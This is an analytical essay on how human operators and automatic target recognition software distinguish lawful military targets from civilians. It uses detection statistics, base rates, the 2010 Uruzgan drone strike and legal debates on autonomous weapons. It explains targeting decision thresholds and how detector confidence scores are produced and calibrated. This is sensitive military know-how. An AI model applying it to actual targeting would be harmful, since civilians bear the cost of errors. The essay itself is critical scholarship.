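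Knowing a vehicle's model helps an operator even less against irregular fighters, who avoid recognisable military vehicles. If fighters and farmers drive the same pickup, an operator who can name its make and year still has no evidence about who is in it. Even knowing that a vehicle belongs to the enemy does not settle whether it may lawfully be attacked, because enemy ambulances are protected. To measure how well operators tell valid targets from invalid ones, a military has to score their decisions by whether the law and their orders allowed an attack, which a vehicle recognition test does not do.

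### Hits, false alarms and the operator's criterion

Signal detection theory describes how people decide on imperfect evidence. An operator forms an impression of how strongly an object resembles a valid target. That impression is stronger on average for valid targets, but some launchers and some farm machinery look alike, so the impressions from valid and invalid targets overlap. The operator therefore needs a criterion, the strength of evidence above which they judge an object to be valid.

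Flagging a valid target is a hit, and letting it pass is a miss. Flagging an invalid object is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of valid targets that the operator flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of invalid objects that the operator flags. Sensitivity, written *d*′ and pronounced "d-prime", combines the two:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate).

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. An operator who flags the same proportion of valid and invalid objects has a *d*′ of zero, and a higher *d*′ means less overlap between the two groups.

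OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, shows why sensitivity needs its own measure. Two people take a memory test in which half the faces are old and half are new. One calls 84% of the old faces old and 16% of the new ones old. The other has 98% hits but 50% false alarms. The first person gets 84% of the answers right and the second 74%, yet both have a sensitivity (*d*′) of about 2. Their memories are equally good, but the second person is more willing to say "old".

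The percentage of correct answers is even more misleading when targets are rare. If 10 of 100 vehicles in a district are valid targets, an operator who never flags a vehicle still classifies 90 correctly.

A commander who orders operators to flag only what they are sure of raises their criterion but leaves *d*′ unchanged. If the person with 84% hits and 16% false alarms became strict enough to cut false alarms to 2%, hits would fall to about 50%. A closer camera, a second kind of sensor or better training can raise *d*′ by separating the two groups further. At a *d*′ of 3, with the criterion midway between the groups, hits would rise from 84% to about 93% and false alarms would fall from 16% to about 7%.

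### When valid targets are rare

An operator who has flagged a vehicle as a target needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That likelihood depends on the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the base rate, which is the share of valid targets among all the candidates the operator examines.

Suppose an operator examines 100 vehicles, of which 10 are valid targets, with a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The operator flags 9 of the 10 valid vehicles and 9 of the 90 invalid ones. Only half of the flagged vehicles are valid targets, even though the operator judges 90% of all the vehicles correctly.

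The table shows what it takes for a flag to be right 95% of the time.

| Valid vehicles in 100 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% | 0.5% | 3.8 | 95% |
| 10 | 39% | 0.23% | 2.6 | 95% |
| 50 | 90% | 10% | 2.6 | 90% |
| 50 | 90% | 4.7% | 3.0 | 95% |

To keep finding 90% of the valid vehicles, the operator must cut false alarms from 10% to about 0.5%, a factor of nearly 20. This requires sensitivity to rise from about 2.6 to 3.8. In the third row, the operator makes the flags just as reliable by being stricter, with no gain in sensitivity, but misses about six of the ten valid targets. If half the vehicles are valid, a false-alarm rate of about 4.7% is enough.

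The likelihood ratio of a flag, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, expresses the same result more compactly. For the original operator, it is 9. Multiplying the odds before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it. With 10 valid vehicles among 100, the odds start at 1 to 9, and a ratio of 9 makes them even. A certainty of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, requires a ratio of 171 when one vehicle in ten is valid, but only 19 when half are.

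The likelihood ratio also shows when evidence is useless. If men open gates as often at family homes as at a headquarters, the drone footage from Mosul had a ratio of 1 and did not change the odds. Identifying a pickup does not change them either if fighters and farmers are equally likely to drive one.

Operators do not choose the base rate and may not know it. It depends on who drew up the list of candidates and how carefully. A crew told to search a whole district for launchers faces a lower base rate than one given a short list by good analysts. In the example, a crew that believes half its candidates are valid will think a flagged vehicle is 90% likely to be a valid target. If only a tenth are valid, the true figure is 50%, but the crew cannot tell this from the screen. The same arithmetic applies when a machine flags the vehicle.

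The exact values of *d*′ are less certain than the percentages because they assume that valid and invalid objects produce bell curves of equal width. OECS notes that real data often depart from this assumption. The assumption matters most for very low false-alarm rates, which depend on the far tail of the curve. The required false-alarm rate of 0.5% comes from counting vehicles, so it does not depend on the assumption.

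### What a second look adds

A second observer, with the same 90% hits and 10% false alarms, could examine each vehicle independently, with the crew acting only if both observers flag it. The second flag would multiply the odds by 9 again, from even to 9 to 1, raising the certainty from 50% to 90%. In the group of 100, about 8 valid vehicles and 1 invalid one would be flagged by both. The pair would miss more valid vehicles, finding 81% of them instead of the 90% a single observer finds. A third independent flag would raise the certainty to almost 99%.

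This works only if the observers make their mistakes independently. Suppose they watch the same video, in which pipe under a tarpaulin looks like a launcher, and the second observer wrongly confirms half of the invalid vehicles that fooled the first. If the second observer also confirms 95% of the valid ones, a second confirmation raises the certainty that a vehicle is valid only from 50% to about 66%. If the second observer repeats the first one's answer, the certainty stays at 50%.

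Another hour of video from the same angle may add little, while a brief look from the other side could identify the object. A second analyst is also a weaker check if he already knows the first one's opinion. *Disagreements help team perception, study finds* (2020) reports an experiment in which 39 two-person teams named 10 armoured vehicles from pictures and videos taken at different angles. Teams with more frequent disagreements did better overall, whether or not the disagreements themselves led to more correct answers. This fits the idea that a partner is most useful when he sees something different. But the result is a correlation, and teams that disagreed more may also have looked more carefully.

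### How the cost of a mistake sets the threshold

The 95% in these calculations is an illustration. The law sets no numerical threshold and instead uses verbal standards such as "reasonable certainty". Decision theory can be used to calculate a threshold if somebody puts values on the two possible mistakes, attacking an invalid target and failing to attack a valid one.

Let *p* be the probability that the object is a valid target, *H* the harm of striking an invalid one, and *L* the loss from sparing a valid one. Striking carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*H*, and holding fire carries an expected cost of *pL*. Striking has the lower expected cost when

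*p* > *H* / (*H* + *L*).

This has the same form as the threshold that follows from Schmitt and Schauss's formula, but it uses the loss from sparing the target instead of the benefit of hitting it. A commander who sets a threshold of 95% is making a value judgement, stated or not, that a wrongful strike is 19 times as bad as a missed target.

Trsek, an American air force officer, uses a simpler formula in which risk is the probability of misidentifying a target multiplied by the consequence. He argues that political leaders or commanders could set an autonomous weapon's required confidence in advance for each type of target. He accepts that a high threshold may cause the mission to fail, because the weapon will not fire when its confidence is too low. His formula includes the harm of a wrongful strike but not the harm of holding fire, which *L* represents.

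Like Schmitt and Schauss's formula, the threshold sets no minimum level of certainty, so Haque's objection to balancing applies to it too. The threshold can at most raise the required certainty above whatever minimum the law sets.

The formula also compares only striking and sparing, although the crew can often wait. Suppose a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed target, which makes the threshold for striking 80%. If one flag puts the probability that a vehicle is a valid target at 50%, the formula favours sparing it. A second independent look would either raise the probability to 90%, which is enough to strike, or lower it to 10%, in which case the crew can turn to something else. As long as the crew can safely wait, the second look is therefore better than either immediate choice.

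*H* and *L* are not fixed quantities that someone can look up, either. The loss from sparing a launcher is much greater when it is about to fire than when it is parked for the night. The harm of a mistake falls mostly on the people in the lorry, who have no say in its value. *H* also omits bystanders, whom a strike may kill even when the target is valid.

The formula also applies to only one strike at a time. If a force attacked 900 objects and each was 95% likely to be a valid target, it should expect to hit 45 invalid ones. Roughly 900 were reportedly attacked in the first 12 hours of the attack on Iran. A commander might accept a 5% risk of error in a single strike but still find 45 invalid strikes unacceptable.

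### How well people do without help

War records are of little use for calculating error rates. *Who Goes There*, a report on friendly fire by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the U.S. Congress, attributes 35 of 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War to friendly fire. Nine British soldiers also died when American aircraft destroyed their armoured carriers. But nobody knows how often crews looked at a friendly vehicle and correctly held fire, so we cannot calculate a false-alarm rate from these deaths. That requires experiments in which researchers know what every object is.

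Bryant and Smith ran an experiment at a Canadian defence laboratory with 30 volunteers, who were laboratory employees, students and other people from local universities. Each played an infantry soldier in a modified computer game. Figures crossed an urban scene one at a time, and the volunteers had to shoot only the enemies, without any machine advice. They played ten rounds of 20 figures each, half of them enemies. Friends and enemies differed in their uniforms, their rifles, the direction in which they moved and whether they paused. In the first and last rounds, these cues were completely reliable. In each of the other rounds, two figures had one feature that belonged to the other side.

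Average hit rates were above 80% in every round, and average false-alarm rates ranged from 15% to 25%, so even when every cue was reliable, the volunteers shot at least roughly one in six friends. Bryant and Smith note that no commander would want such a rate, though they needed many false alarms to compare the rounds.

The misleading features did not measurably change the volunteers' sensitivity, but they shifted the criterion slightly. The direction of the shift is uncertain because Bryant and Smith interpret positive values of their measure as readiness to shoot, while under their printed formula positive values indicate reluctance. The hit rates they report fit the formula better than their interpretation.

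Half the figures in this game were enemies, and the volunteers knew it. A player who shot at 85% of the enemies and 20% of the other figures, both within the range that Bryant and Smith found, would be right in about 81% of decisions to shoot. If only one figure in ten were an enemy, the same rates would make about 32% of those decisions right. Trained soldiers might do better, and so might anyone who knew that a mistake would kill a real person. But the task might be harder outside the game, which had no civilians and gave players clear rules for telling the two sides apart.

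An American experiment came closer to an operator's work. In *Multi-Aircraft Video* (2008), Plantz, Warfield and colleagues showed 16 Air Force employees real video from a very small aircraft flying about 50 metres above the ground. The employees looked for particular trucks, vans, SUVs and shelters, with photographs of the targets on a second screen. In each five-minute trial, they watched either one video or four at once. They found about 78% of the targets with one video and 68% with four, but the two kinds of trial used different footage, so the extra videos may not have caused the difference. Making the videos smaller on the screen had no significant effect on the share of targets found.

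An earlier experiment in the same programme, with 24 participants, had a different result. The number of targets that people detected did not change significantly as they went from one video to two and then four, but they raised more false alarms and generally became less confident. Counting only the detected targets would have made it seem that one person could watch four aircraft as well as one. *Target Acquisition Involving Multiple Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Carretta, Patzek and colleagues, 2009) describes the method, and Plantz and colleagues summarise the results.

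These video experiments produced counts of false alarms but no false-alarm rates, because a video does not contain a fixed number of invalid objects to flag. Without a rate, nobody can calculate *d*′ or how reliable a flag would be at another base rate. The participants also matched objects to photographs, which tests whether they can find a given van, not whether they can judge if it is a valid target.

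Results may not carry over from one group of observers to another either. IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, found in one set of tests that the observer's state affected the false-alarm rate much more than the amount of clutter in the scene did. Following accepted practice, the testers had used observers whose learning had levelled off and had not varied the observers' state. IDA advised against using its model to predict false alarms until researchers understood this effect, and limited the model to the scenario of the test, in which targets were unusually dense. Conditions are very different for a tired crew searching a district with few targets.

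Five-minute trials also cannot show what happens after several hours on watch. Standard laboratory studies of vigilance are an imperfect guide because, as Wohleber (2019) points out in *Vigilance and Automation*, a person who supervises several aircraft has to keep switching between tasks and has automation to help.

Training improves performance. O'Kane and O'Connor report that 109 soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, became significantly better at recognising military vehicles through thermal sights after using software that taught them where engines and exhausts appear as hot spots. Such training helps soldiers distinguish one type of vehicle from another, so it would be of little use where both sides drive the same pickup.

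Measurements for uninhabited aircraft are still scarce. Guo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Determining Human Perceptual Envelope in Fixed Wing UAV Surveillance*, knew of no earlier work that quantified how hard it is to see targets in video from these aircraft, particularly in extreme conditions. Demonstrating a very low false-alarm rate also takes many trials. When a person makes no false alarms in 25 trials, researchers commonly record half an error, which gives a rate of 2%, four times the 0.5% required in the example with 10 valid vehicles. To be 95% confident that an operator's true rate is below 0.5%, a tester would have to show that operator about 600 invalid objects and get no false alarms, whereas each of Bryant and Smith's volunteers saw 100 invalid objects.

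## What context is, and how it changes the answer

To score an operator's decisions, a researcher has to know which objects were valid targets, and the sensor image is often not enough to tell. Context means the facts outside the image, about place, time, behaviour, purpose and mission, that determine what the image means. A fact is context if changing it would change the target's legal status while the image stayed the same. The load under the lorry's tarpaulin is therefore context, but the driver's name usually isn't, unless it identifies the driver as an enemy officer.

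### Where the law asks for more than the picture

Context matters in judging objects because, under the definition of a military objective, an object can contribute to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use. A camera is best at showing an object's nature. A rocket launcher, for example, is recognisable on sight and is military whatever it is doing. Location matters when the ground itself is important, as with a bridge that enemy troops must cross, and an analyst needs a map and some knowledge of the enemy's plans to establish that. Use is what the object is doing now. Video can show a machine gun firing from a farmhouse window but not a command post in the cellar. Purpose is how somebody intends to use the object later, which a camera cannot show.

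The test of definite military advantage also depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge that meets the test on Monday may no longer meet it on Tuesday, after the last enemy battalion has crossed, even though photographs from the two days are identical.

Whether a person is a valid target depends on what group they belong to, what they are doing, and their condition, such as whether they have surrendered or been disabled by a wound. One image can fit several combinations of these facts.

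### One man beside a road

Suppose an infrared camera shows a man walking beside an unpaved road with a long, thin object on his shoulder. The picture is too coarse to show what he is wearing or carrying. The table shows how the rules on distinction apply to him under six sets of facts.

| What else is true | May the operator attack him? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| He is an enemy soldier carrying a shovel | Yes | His membership of the enemy's armed forces |
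| He is a farmer carrying a pipe to mend a ditch | No | He is a civilian |
| He is a shepherd carrying a rifle against thieves | No | He is armed but takes no part in hostilities |
| He is a farmer helping fighters to set up and fire a rocket | Yes, while he does so | His conduct |
| He is the same farmer a week later, back at work with a pipe | No | His part in the fighting is over |
| He is an enemy soldier approaching with a white flag on a pole, clearly surrendering | No | His surrender |

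Even if the answer is yes, the operator still has to consider bystanders and the orders in force. If the operator cannot establish any of these facts, the man counts as a civilian under the rule on doubt.

A better camera would help with some of the rows. It could tell a rifle from a pipe and might pick out the white cloth, but it could not tell the shepherd's rifle from a fighter's, or an enemy soldier with a shovel from a farmer with one if both wear ordinary clothes. The object in the man's hands is also a poor guide to whether the operator may attack him. The operator is allowed to attack the soldier with the shovel but not the shepherd with the rifle, so a crew that spends its time trying to identify the object may be working on the wrong question.

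In the hardest case, which falls between two rows, the farmer is walking home along the same road an hour after the rocket has gone. Lawyers still dispute when his protection returns, so the operator has no agreed answer.

### Five layers that age at different speeds

Context comes in layers, which tend to reach the operator from different people. One layer is the immediate scene around the man, including who is with him and what he is approaching. The operator can usually see this by widening the camera's view, but this loses detail. The scene goes out of date within seconds, when a child comes through a gate or the man puts the object down.

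The next layer of context is what happened earlier. Video from an hour ago may show that the man took the long object from a weapons store, or from a plumber's van. That information no longer applies to the person on the screen if the crew loses sight of the man and starts tracking somebody else. Information about a building can also become outdated when its use changes, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

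An operator who knows local custom knows how ordinary people in a district dress, travel, pray and arm themselves. Customs take years to change, so what a crew learned on its last tour probably still holds in the same place, but it may be wrong one province away. It can also become wrong overnight, when fighting arrives and families who never used to travel after dark do so to escape.

The position of friendly forces helps to show whether someone is a threat. A man carrying a rocket tube towards a patrol two kilometres away is a more urgent threat than the same man twenty kilometres away. When both sides are moving, information about their positions stays accurate for only minutes. Without it, an operator may also mistake friends for enemies. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a drone strike while a platoon was under fire in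 Helmand province. The mission involved Marines in Afghanistan, a drone crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and a coordinator in California. When information is spread across so many places, a reported position can easily be wrong by the time it reaches the person who needs it.

The commander's purpose determines whether destroying the target would bring any advantage, and what the orders allow. An operator's knowledge of that purpose goes out of date whenever the plan changes, which may happen without any change on the screen. He can see a child at a gate for himself, but somebody has to tell him that a bridge no longer matters to the plan.

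### Perceiving, understanding and projecting

Psychologists use the term "situation awareness" for an operator's grasp of all this. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, divides it into three levels. At the first, the operator perceives what is present, such as a man heading north with a long object. At the second, the operator understands what it means, for example that the man is a farmer on his way to a ditch. At the third, the operator projects what will happen next, such as the man reaching the checkpoint in ten minutes and walking past it.

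Each level depends on the one below, but an operator can succeed at the first and still fail at the second. The experiments with trucks and shelters in aerial video mostly tested the first level, along with the skill of matching an object to a photograph. Applying the law requires the other two as well. Judging whether a man is taking part in hostilities requires understanding, while judging whether a threat is imminent, or what an object's purpose is in the legal sense, requires projection.

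### Uruzgan, 21 February 2010

An American strike in Uruzgan, a province in central Afghanistan, shows how operators can watch people for hours and still misunderstand them. *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020), part of an essay on the research blog Geographical Imaginations, describes three helicopters taking off at 2.45 in the morning for a special forces operation. Two SUVs and a pickup truck were soon driving through the hills, about five and a half kilometres from the troops at the village of Khod. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (2011), a Predator crew in Nevada, video analysts in Florida, an AC-130 aircraft crew and the unit on the ground tracked the convoy for more than four hours, trying to decide whether it was friend or foe.

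Coalition aircraft then attacked the vehicles. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reported that more than 30 civilians were in them, and that up to 23 people were killed and 12 injured. A later Los Angeles Times report gave at least 15 dead.

The next part of the essay, Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, uses the investigation file to follow the final hours. It openly criticizes the Predator crew, but quotes their conversation and testimony at such length that readers can often check its interpretation against the crew's words.

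The crew saw cold patches on men's chests in the infrared image and concluded that the men were hiding weapons under their clothes. When the passengers stopped to pray at dawn, the sensor operator said that this was what the Taliban do, though any devout Muslim does the same. The Florida analysts reported one child near one of the SUVs, and then two. The pilot passed this on as "possible children". When the crew thought they saw a scuffle, the pilot told the controller directing aircraft for the ground commander that the men might be using human shields. Afghan soldiers with the American unit said from local knowledge that nobody came down from there at night with headlights on, and took the vehicles for reinforcements.

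Shortly before seven, two F-15 jets roared overhead, and the convoy turned west, away from the troops. The crew and the controller began to ask whether it was trying to outflank the troops. The lead analyst in Florida messaged that the vehicles were too far away for that and seemed to be leaving the area, but the crew never passed her view on. An investigator later asked the controller whether the convoy could have done anything to prevent the attack, and he said it could have travelled north.

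Longer observation should have helped the crew, but they took almost everything they saw as a sign of hostility. They treated a possible rifle as evidence of hostility and, like the coalition in the Mosul case, explained the absence of rifles as concealment, so no amount of video could have cleared the people in the vehicles. Seeing no rifle should have made them less suspicious. If fighters show a weapon during an hour of watching in 60% of cases and civilians in 20%, an hour without one should lower a 50% suspicion that someone is a fighter to about 33%.

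The picture was less clear than the length of the surveillance suggests. A military lawyer who watched the feed called its resolution fairly poor. The analysts counted 21 men and no women, yet one of the women aboard later said that men and women had got out to pray. The error was therefore partly one of perception. But the most important missing information was who these people were and why they were travelling, which the camera was unlikely to show.

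The convoy's distance from the troops should have been easier to establish. When the aircraft struck, the convoy was about 15 kilometres away from them, nearly three times as far as at the start. But Colonel Gus Benton, a senior special forces commander at Bagram, believed it had been getting closer. He had been told about the vehicles while still in his quarters and assumed they had advanced by the time he reached the operations centre. He admitted missing the symbol on the video that showed their direction.

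Officers who knew how far away the vehicles were disagreed about how soon they could reach the ground commander. He thought they could do it in 15 to 20 minutes, an officer who arranged air support at Kandahar thought 35 to 45 minutes, and one of the helicopter pilots thought about three hours. Staff at Kandahar had measured the distance as 12.8 kilometres in a straight line. The convoy had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour on dirt tracks. At that speed, the straight-line distance would take 48 minutes, and the trip by road would take longer. The ground commander's estimate required an average of at least 38 kilometres an hour. The vehicles had recently sped up, but nothing in the essay suggests that they were going that fast.

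Context also changed as people passed it along. The ground commander had asked for aircraft as a precaution, using the informal label "AirTIC". "TIC" stands for troops in contact, meaning soldiers are exchanging fire with the enemy. By the time the request reached the helicopter crews, it had become an ordinary TIC. The crews had no access to the Predator's video and took off believing that the Taliban were about to overrun an American team.

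Meanwhile, staff at Kandahar had reached a better answer. The lawyer there saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He thought rifles proved little in a country where, he said, everybody has a weapon, and he recommended a show of force. His commander agreed to send other helicopters to stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. The ground commander did not know this. Intercepted radio calls about fighters gathering had convinced him that the convoy was about to complete an encirclement, and he had decided to let the helicopters already there attack. The staff at Kandahar thought those helicopters were there to defend Khod.

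Major General Timothy McHale led the official investigation. According to U.S. Forces Afghanistan's summary of his findings, the ground commander had been patient but did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles, where they were, which way they were heading or what they were likely to do. Those gaps cover all three of Endsley's levels. The command posts had failed to give the commander the evidence and analysis showing that the convoy was not a threat. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010) quotes the report's finding that the Predator crew "ignored or downplayed" contrary information. General Stanley McChrystal, the coalition commander, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

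McHale also recommended that the military drop the term "military-age male", because it had come to presume hostility. The army's later guidance gave a similar warning about the word "flanking". These are sensible corrections, since both terms sound like descriptions but also interpret what was seen. A change of vocabulary would not, however, resolve the disagreement over the pilot's defence. He said he had made the most conservative call available, meaning the safest for the troops. An investigator who had commanded a brigade took "conservative" to mean holding fire, because he was thinking of the people who might be fired on.

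### What the rules leave to the person who applies them

The officers in Uruzgan had a rule about imminent threats, a map and a measured distance, but they still disagreed about whether the convoy posed an imminent threat. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) argues that this kind of gap between a rule and its application is unavoidable. Suchman, an anthropologist who has studied how people work with machines, wrote the paper for a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons.

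Suchman begins by arguing that following any rule takes judgement. A rule sets out what to do under certain conditions, but someone has to recognise when those conditions exist. A second rule could describe how to recognise them, but someone would then have to judge when that rule applies, and so on. People avoid this regress by using skills that the rule assumes but does not spell out. She considers this looseness useful because it lets one general instruction work in situations its writers never imagined.

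She then applies this to distinction. The law gives no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition procedure. Additional Protocol I defines civilians only by exclusion and leaves the observer to judge who is one. She argues that the designers of a machine that acts on its own must specify unambiguously the conditions under which it should act. She concludes that, since nobody can specify these conditions, a weapon that selects human targets by itself cannot comply with the law, and states should prohibit it.

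She supports the last steps with a distinction that the computer scientist David Parnas drew in the 1980s, during the debate over American missile defence. Testers can check that software meets its specification, but they cannot check by simulation whether it will correctly identify, in a real war, the kind of situation the specification was written for.

Suchman's argument about rules is persuasive, and "imminent" is a good example of it. Militaries have tried to address the problem by writing context down. *Discrimination in the Age of Drone Warfare* (Mélançon, 2018) describes signature strikes, in which American forces attacked groups of unidentified men who matched a list of characteristics associated with terrorist activity. Someone must still judge whether four men loading a truck at night match the list for the reason its compilers had in mind. Suchman adds that signatures encourage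 stereotyping in place of intelligence work.

Suchman presents her case as resting on empirical evidence rather than principle, yet she concludes that the problem is unsolvable for machines, which no record of failures up to 2016 could establish. A system that learns from examples does not need its designers to write out every condition. Suchman anticipated this objection and answered that such systems still depend on data in specified formats, while a battlefield can present anything. This difficulty is closely related to what philosophers call the frame problem. Her description of what machines could do is ten years old, and whether her conclusion holds depends partly on what they can do now.

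Uruzgan is also a reason not to trust human judgement too much. Everyone involved had the capacities that Suchman says the law presupposes. The lawyer and the lead analyst used them well, but the people with the most influence over the decision did not. Suchman accepts that judgement has become harder for soldiers, because fighters mix with civilians, networks carry more information but also more noise, and automation leaves less time to think.

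### Valid targets that nobody has to strike

An operator who has correctly identified a valid target still has to decide whether to attack it, because the law permits force against such a target but does not require it. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) bases an argument against autonomous weapons on this point. The paper assumes that the weapons could obey the law at least as well as soldiers do, which makes its case harder to argue.

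Their main example, taken from the philosopher Michael Walzer, is an episode in George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. An enemy soldier jumped out of a trench and ran along the top of it in full view, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot, but he also wrote that a man holding up his trousers is visibly a fellow creature. The trousers were context for deciding whether to shoot, which Orwell was undoubtedly permitted to do, since they did not affect the soldier's legal status.

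Shany and Shereshevsky argue that human dignity depends partly on this freedom. While a person holds the weapon, someone who could lawfully be killed may still hope to be spared. They also fear the effect on war as a whole. Armies now use only some of the force the law allows, but machines that attacked every lawful target they found could use all of it, all the time.

The two lawyers add that if autonomous weapons greatly reduced the harm done in war, that benefit might outweigh the argument. Designers might also build machines that sometimes refrain, though the lawyers see few signs that states plan to do so.

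The second caveat raises a problem, because if all that matters is that the outcome stays open, a weapon programmed to spare one valid target in ten at random would be enough, and few people would call that mercy. Orwell's restraint seems valuable because he responded to something about the man. If so, the argument depends more on the quality of human reasons than it is meant to. Those reasons can be bad. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that anger and cruelty also move soldiers, and the Predator crew over Uruzgan, who were free to urge restraint, talked about the coming strike with relish.

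There are also practical reasons to hold fire. Before the strike in Uruzgan, the air support officer at Kandahar suggested that following the convoy to see where it went and whom it met might yield better intelligence than stopping it. This would have been good advice even if the passengers had been Taliban.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, extend the point to machine advice. A system is opaque when its users, and often its developers, cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Such a system may correctly label a man as an enemy combatant but miss everything that bears on whether anyone should attack him. They argue that nobody could train it on every fact that might matter, whereas a person can notice something he was not looking for and stop. Opacity makes this worse because the operator cannot tell which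 facts the system took into account. If it marks the man beside the road as a target, the operator does not know whether it responded to the man's route, his companions or the shape on his shoulder, and so cannot tell which layer of context he still needs to check.

Their argument gives weak support for their confidence that machines cannot acquire this sensitivity. They write that if people could codify such abilities, somebody probably would have built them into the systems already. That is at most a reason to doubt that anyone has done so yet, and they report no experiment comparing people with machines on the task. Their practical advice does not depend on this claim about machines. An operator who cannot see what a system considered has good reason to treat its label as an answer about status only, and to decide separately whether to attack.

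### Warships, missiles and empty places

Someone who has worked in naval air defence might object that most of this concerns villages, whereas a missile flying at a ship is military by nature. It has nobody aboard who could surrender, and there is no innocent explanation for its presence. The crew has seconds to respond and may die if they stop to consider context.

Even critics of autonomous weapons largely accept this. Suchman expressly leaves aside defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an uncrewed device posing an imminent threat. Wood and Rebera describe a commander who is close to the limit of what she can responsibly judge and might hand the whole targeting process to an opaque system, but only for incoming missiles and uncrewed aircraft. In these cases nearly all the relevant context is whether the object is what it seems to be and whether it is approaching, and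 radar can establish much of that.

The concession is narrower when people may be aboard. A warship is also military by nature, but its crew can surrender, and the ship may belong to a neutral state or an ally. If a ceasefire began an hour ago, the orders in force may forbid attacking a ship that looks exactly as it did before. When the target is an aircraft on a radar screen, the operator may not know whether it is military at all. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter.

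Whether an area is empty of civilians is part of the context, and someone has to keep that information current, because fishing boats can enter a stretch of sea and refugees can cross a desert. Commanders can reduce the problem by limiting where and for how long a weapon operates, so that what they knew at launch is likely to stay true. This is much harder on land. Some opponents of a ban on autonomous weapons imagine places where the presence of a human body would be enough to identify a valid target. Suchman replies that the edges of combat zones are instead becoming more fluid and disputed. A weapon sent to an area thought to be empty of civilians would need a reliable way to detect any who returned, such as a farmer coming back to his fields.

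## How machines recognise targets, and where recognition fails

To hold fire when a farmer returns to his fields, a weapon must first detect him. Automatic target recognition software finds objects in sensor data and assigns each one to a class, such as "tank" or "person". It now runs both in decision-support systems and on small attack drones. Most public performance figures measure how often the software classifies an object correctly, or how often a drone hits what it aims at. Neither measures how well the software tells valid targets from invalid ones.

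### From sensor data to a track

Suppose a small attack drone is filming the lorry with the long shape under its tarpaulin. The drone's camera produces a stream of images, each a grid of numbers recording the brightness or heat at every point. Like a human observer, the software cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded.

A neural network, which is a long chain of simple calculations, turns these numbers into features. Its early layers respond to edges and patches of contrast, and later layers respond to combinations of them, such as a wheel or a tube. The features come from training rather than from rules written by people. Developers run the network on many labelled images and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the labels. In UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, the Ukrainian military analyst Oleksii Hetman describes drones that compare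 camera images with examples uploaded beforehand. That describes the effect, but a trained network normally keeps only the weights, not the pictures, so an engineer who wants to know why it labelled a lorry as a launcher cannot simply look up the example that the lorry resembled.

The network uses the features to produce a box around the object, a class, and a score between 0 and 1. For example, it might label the lorry "rocket launcher, 0.94". Developers or users choose the score above which the software reports an object, and this threshold works like a human operator's criterion.

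The software then compares the result with the target profile. For a drone sent against launchers, the profile might consist of the class "rocket launcher", a minimum score and the boundaries of a search area. Some older weapons match targets without learned features. The Israeli Harpy detects radar signals, checks each one against a database, and attacks the radar if the signal is not friendly. *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article calling for a ban on autonomous targeting, describes this as weak discrimination. The signal is the same whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a hospital.

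A target profile can contain only what sensors register, such as shape, heat, movement and radio emissions. Sensors cannot register whether someone is a "civilian" or "taking a direct part in hostilities", because these are legal conclusions that people draw from many facts. A programmer could add a uniform's colour or a pair of raised hands to the profile, but these are still physical features used in place of legal status, and they can lead to errors. For example, a shepherd wearing an old army jacket could be mistaken for a soldier.

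Finally, the software links detections from one image to the next into a track. It predicts where the lorry will be a fraction of a second later and treats the detection closest to that prediction as the same lorry. If two similar lorries pass each other, the track can jump to the wrong one.

On many drones, the operator marks the target on a screen and the software only has to track it until impact. The software needs no object classes or target profile to do this, and it would track a school bus as reliably as a tank.

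### What a score of 0.94 means

An output of "rocket launcher, 0.94" does not mean there is a 94% chance that the lorry is a valid target. The first of several reasons is how the network calculates the score.

Suppose the network knows only three classes: lorry, launcher and tank. Its last layer gives each class a raw value, here 2, 5 and 1. A standard formula turns these values into scores that add up to 1:

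*score*(launcher) = *e*^5 / (*e*^2 + *e*^5 + *e*^1) ≈ 0.94.

Raw values of −8, −5 and −9 would give the same score, because only the differences between them matter. The score therefore measures only how much better the object fits "launcher" than the other classes on the list. A combine harvester is none of the three, but the formula still divides the whole score among them, and "launcher" may get most of it. Developers can add a class for "something else", which helps with the kinds of clutter they thought to include.

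A score can serve as a probability only if the detector is well calibrated. This means, for example, that about 94% of the objects it scores at about 0.94 belong to the class. Testers check this by running the detector on many objects whose true class they know and counting how often it is right among objects with similar scores. If only 74% of the objects scored at 0.94 turn out to be launchers, the detector is overconfident. One simple repair is to divide all the raw values by a constant before applying the formula. In this example, dividing by 2 lowers the launcher's score to 0.74. The network still ranks the classes in the same order, so it makes the same mistakes, but its scores now match how often it is right.

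The repair holds only in conditions like those in which the testers did their counting. Fog, a new camera, a different season or a drop in the base rate can make the detector overconfident again without any visible sign.

Even a perfectly calibrated score is only the probability of a class. If only launchers in the district are valid targets, the probability that the lorry is one is

*P*(valid) = *P*(launcher) × *P*(valid, given that it is a launcher).

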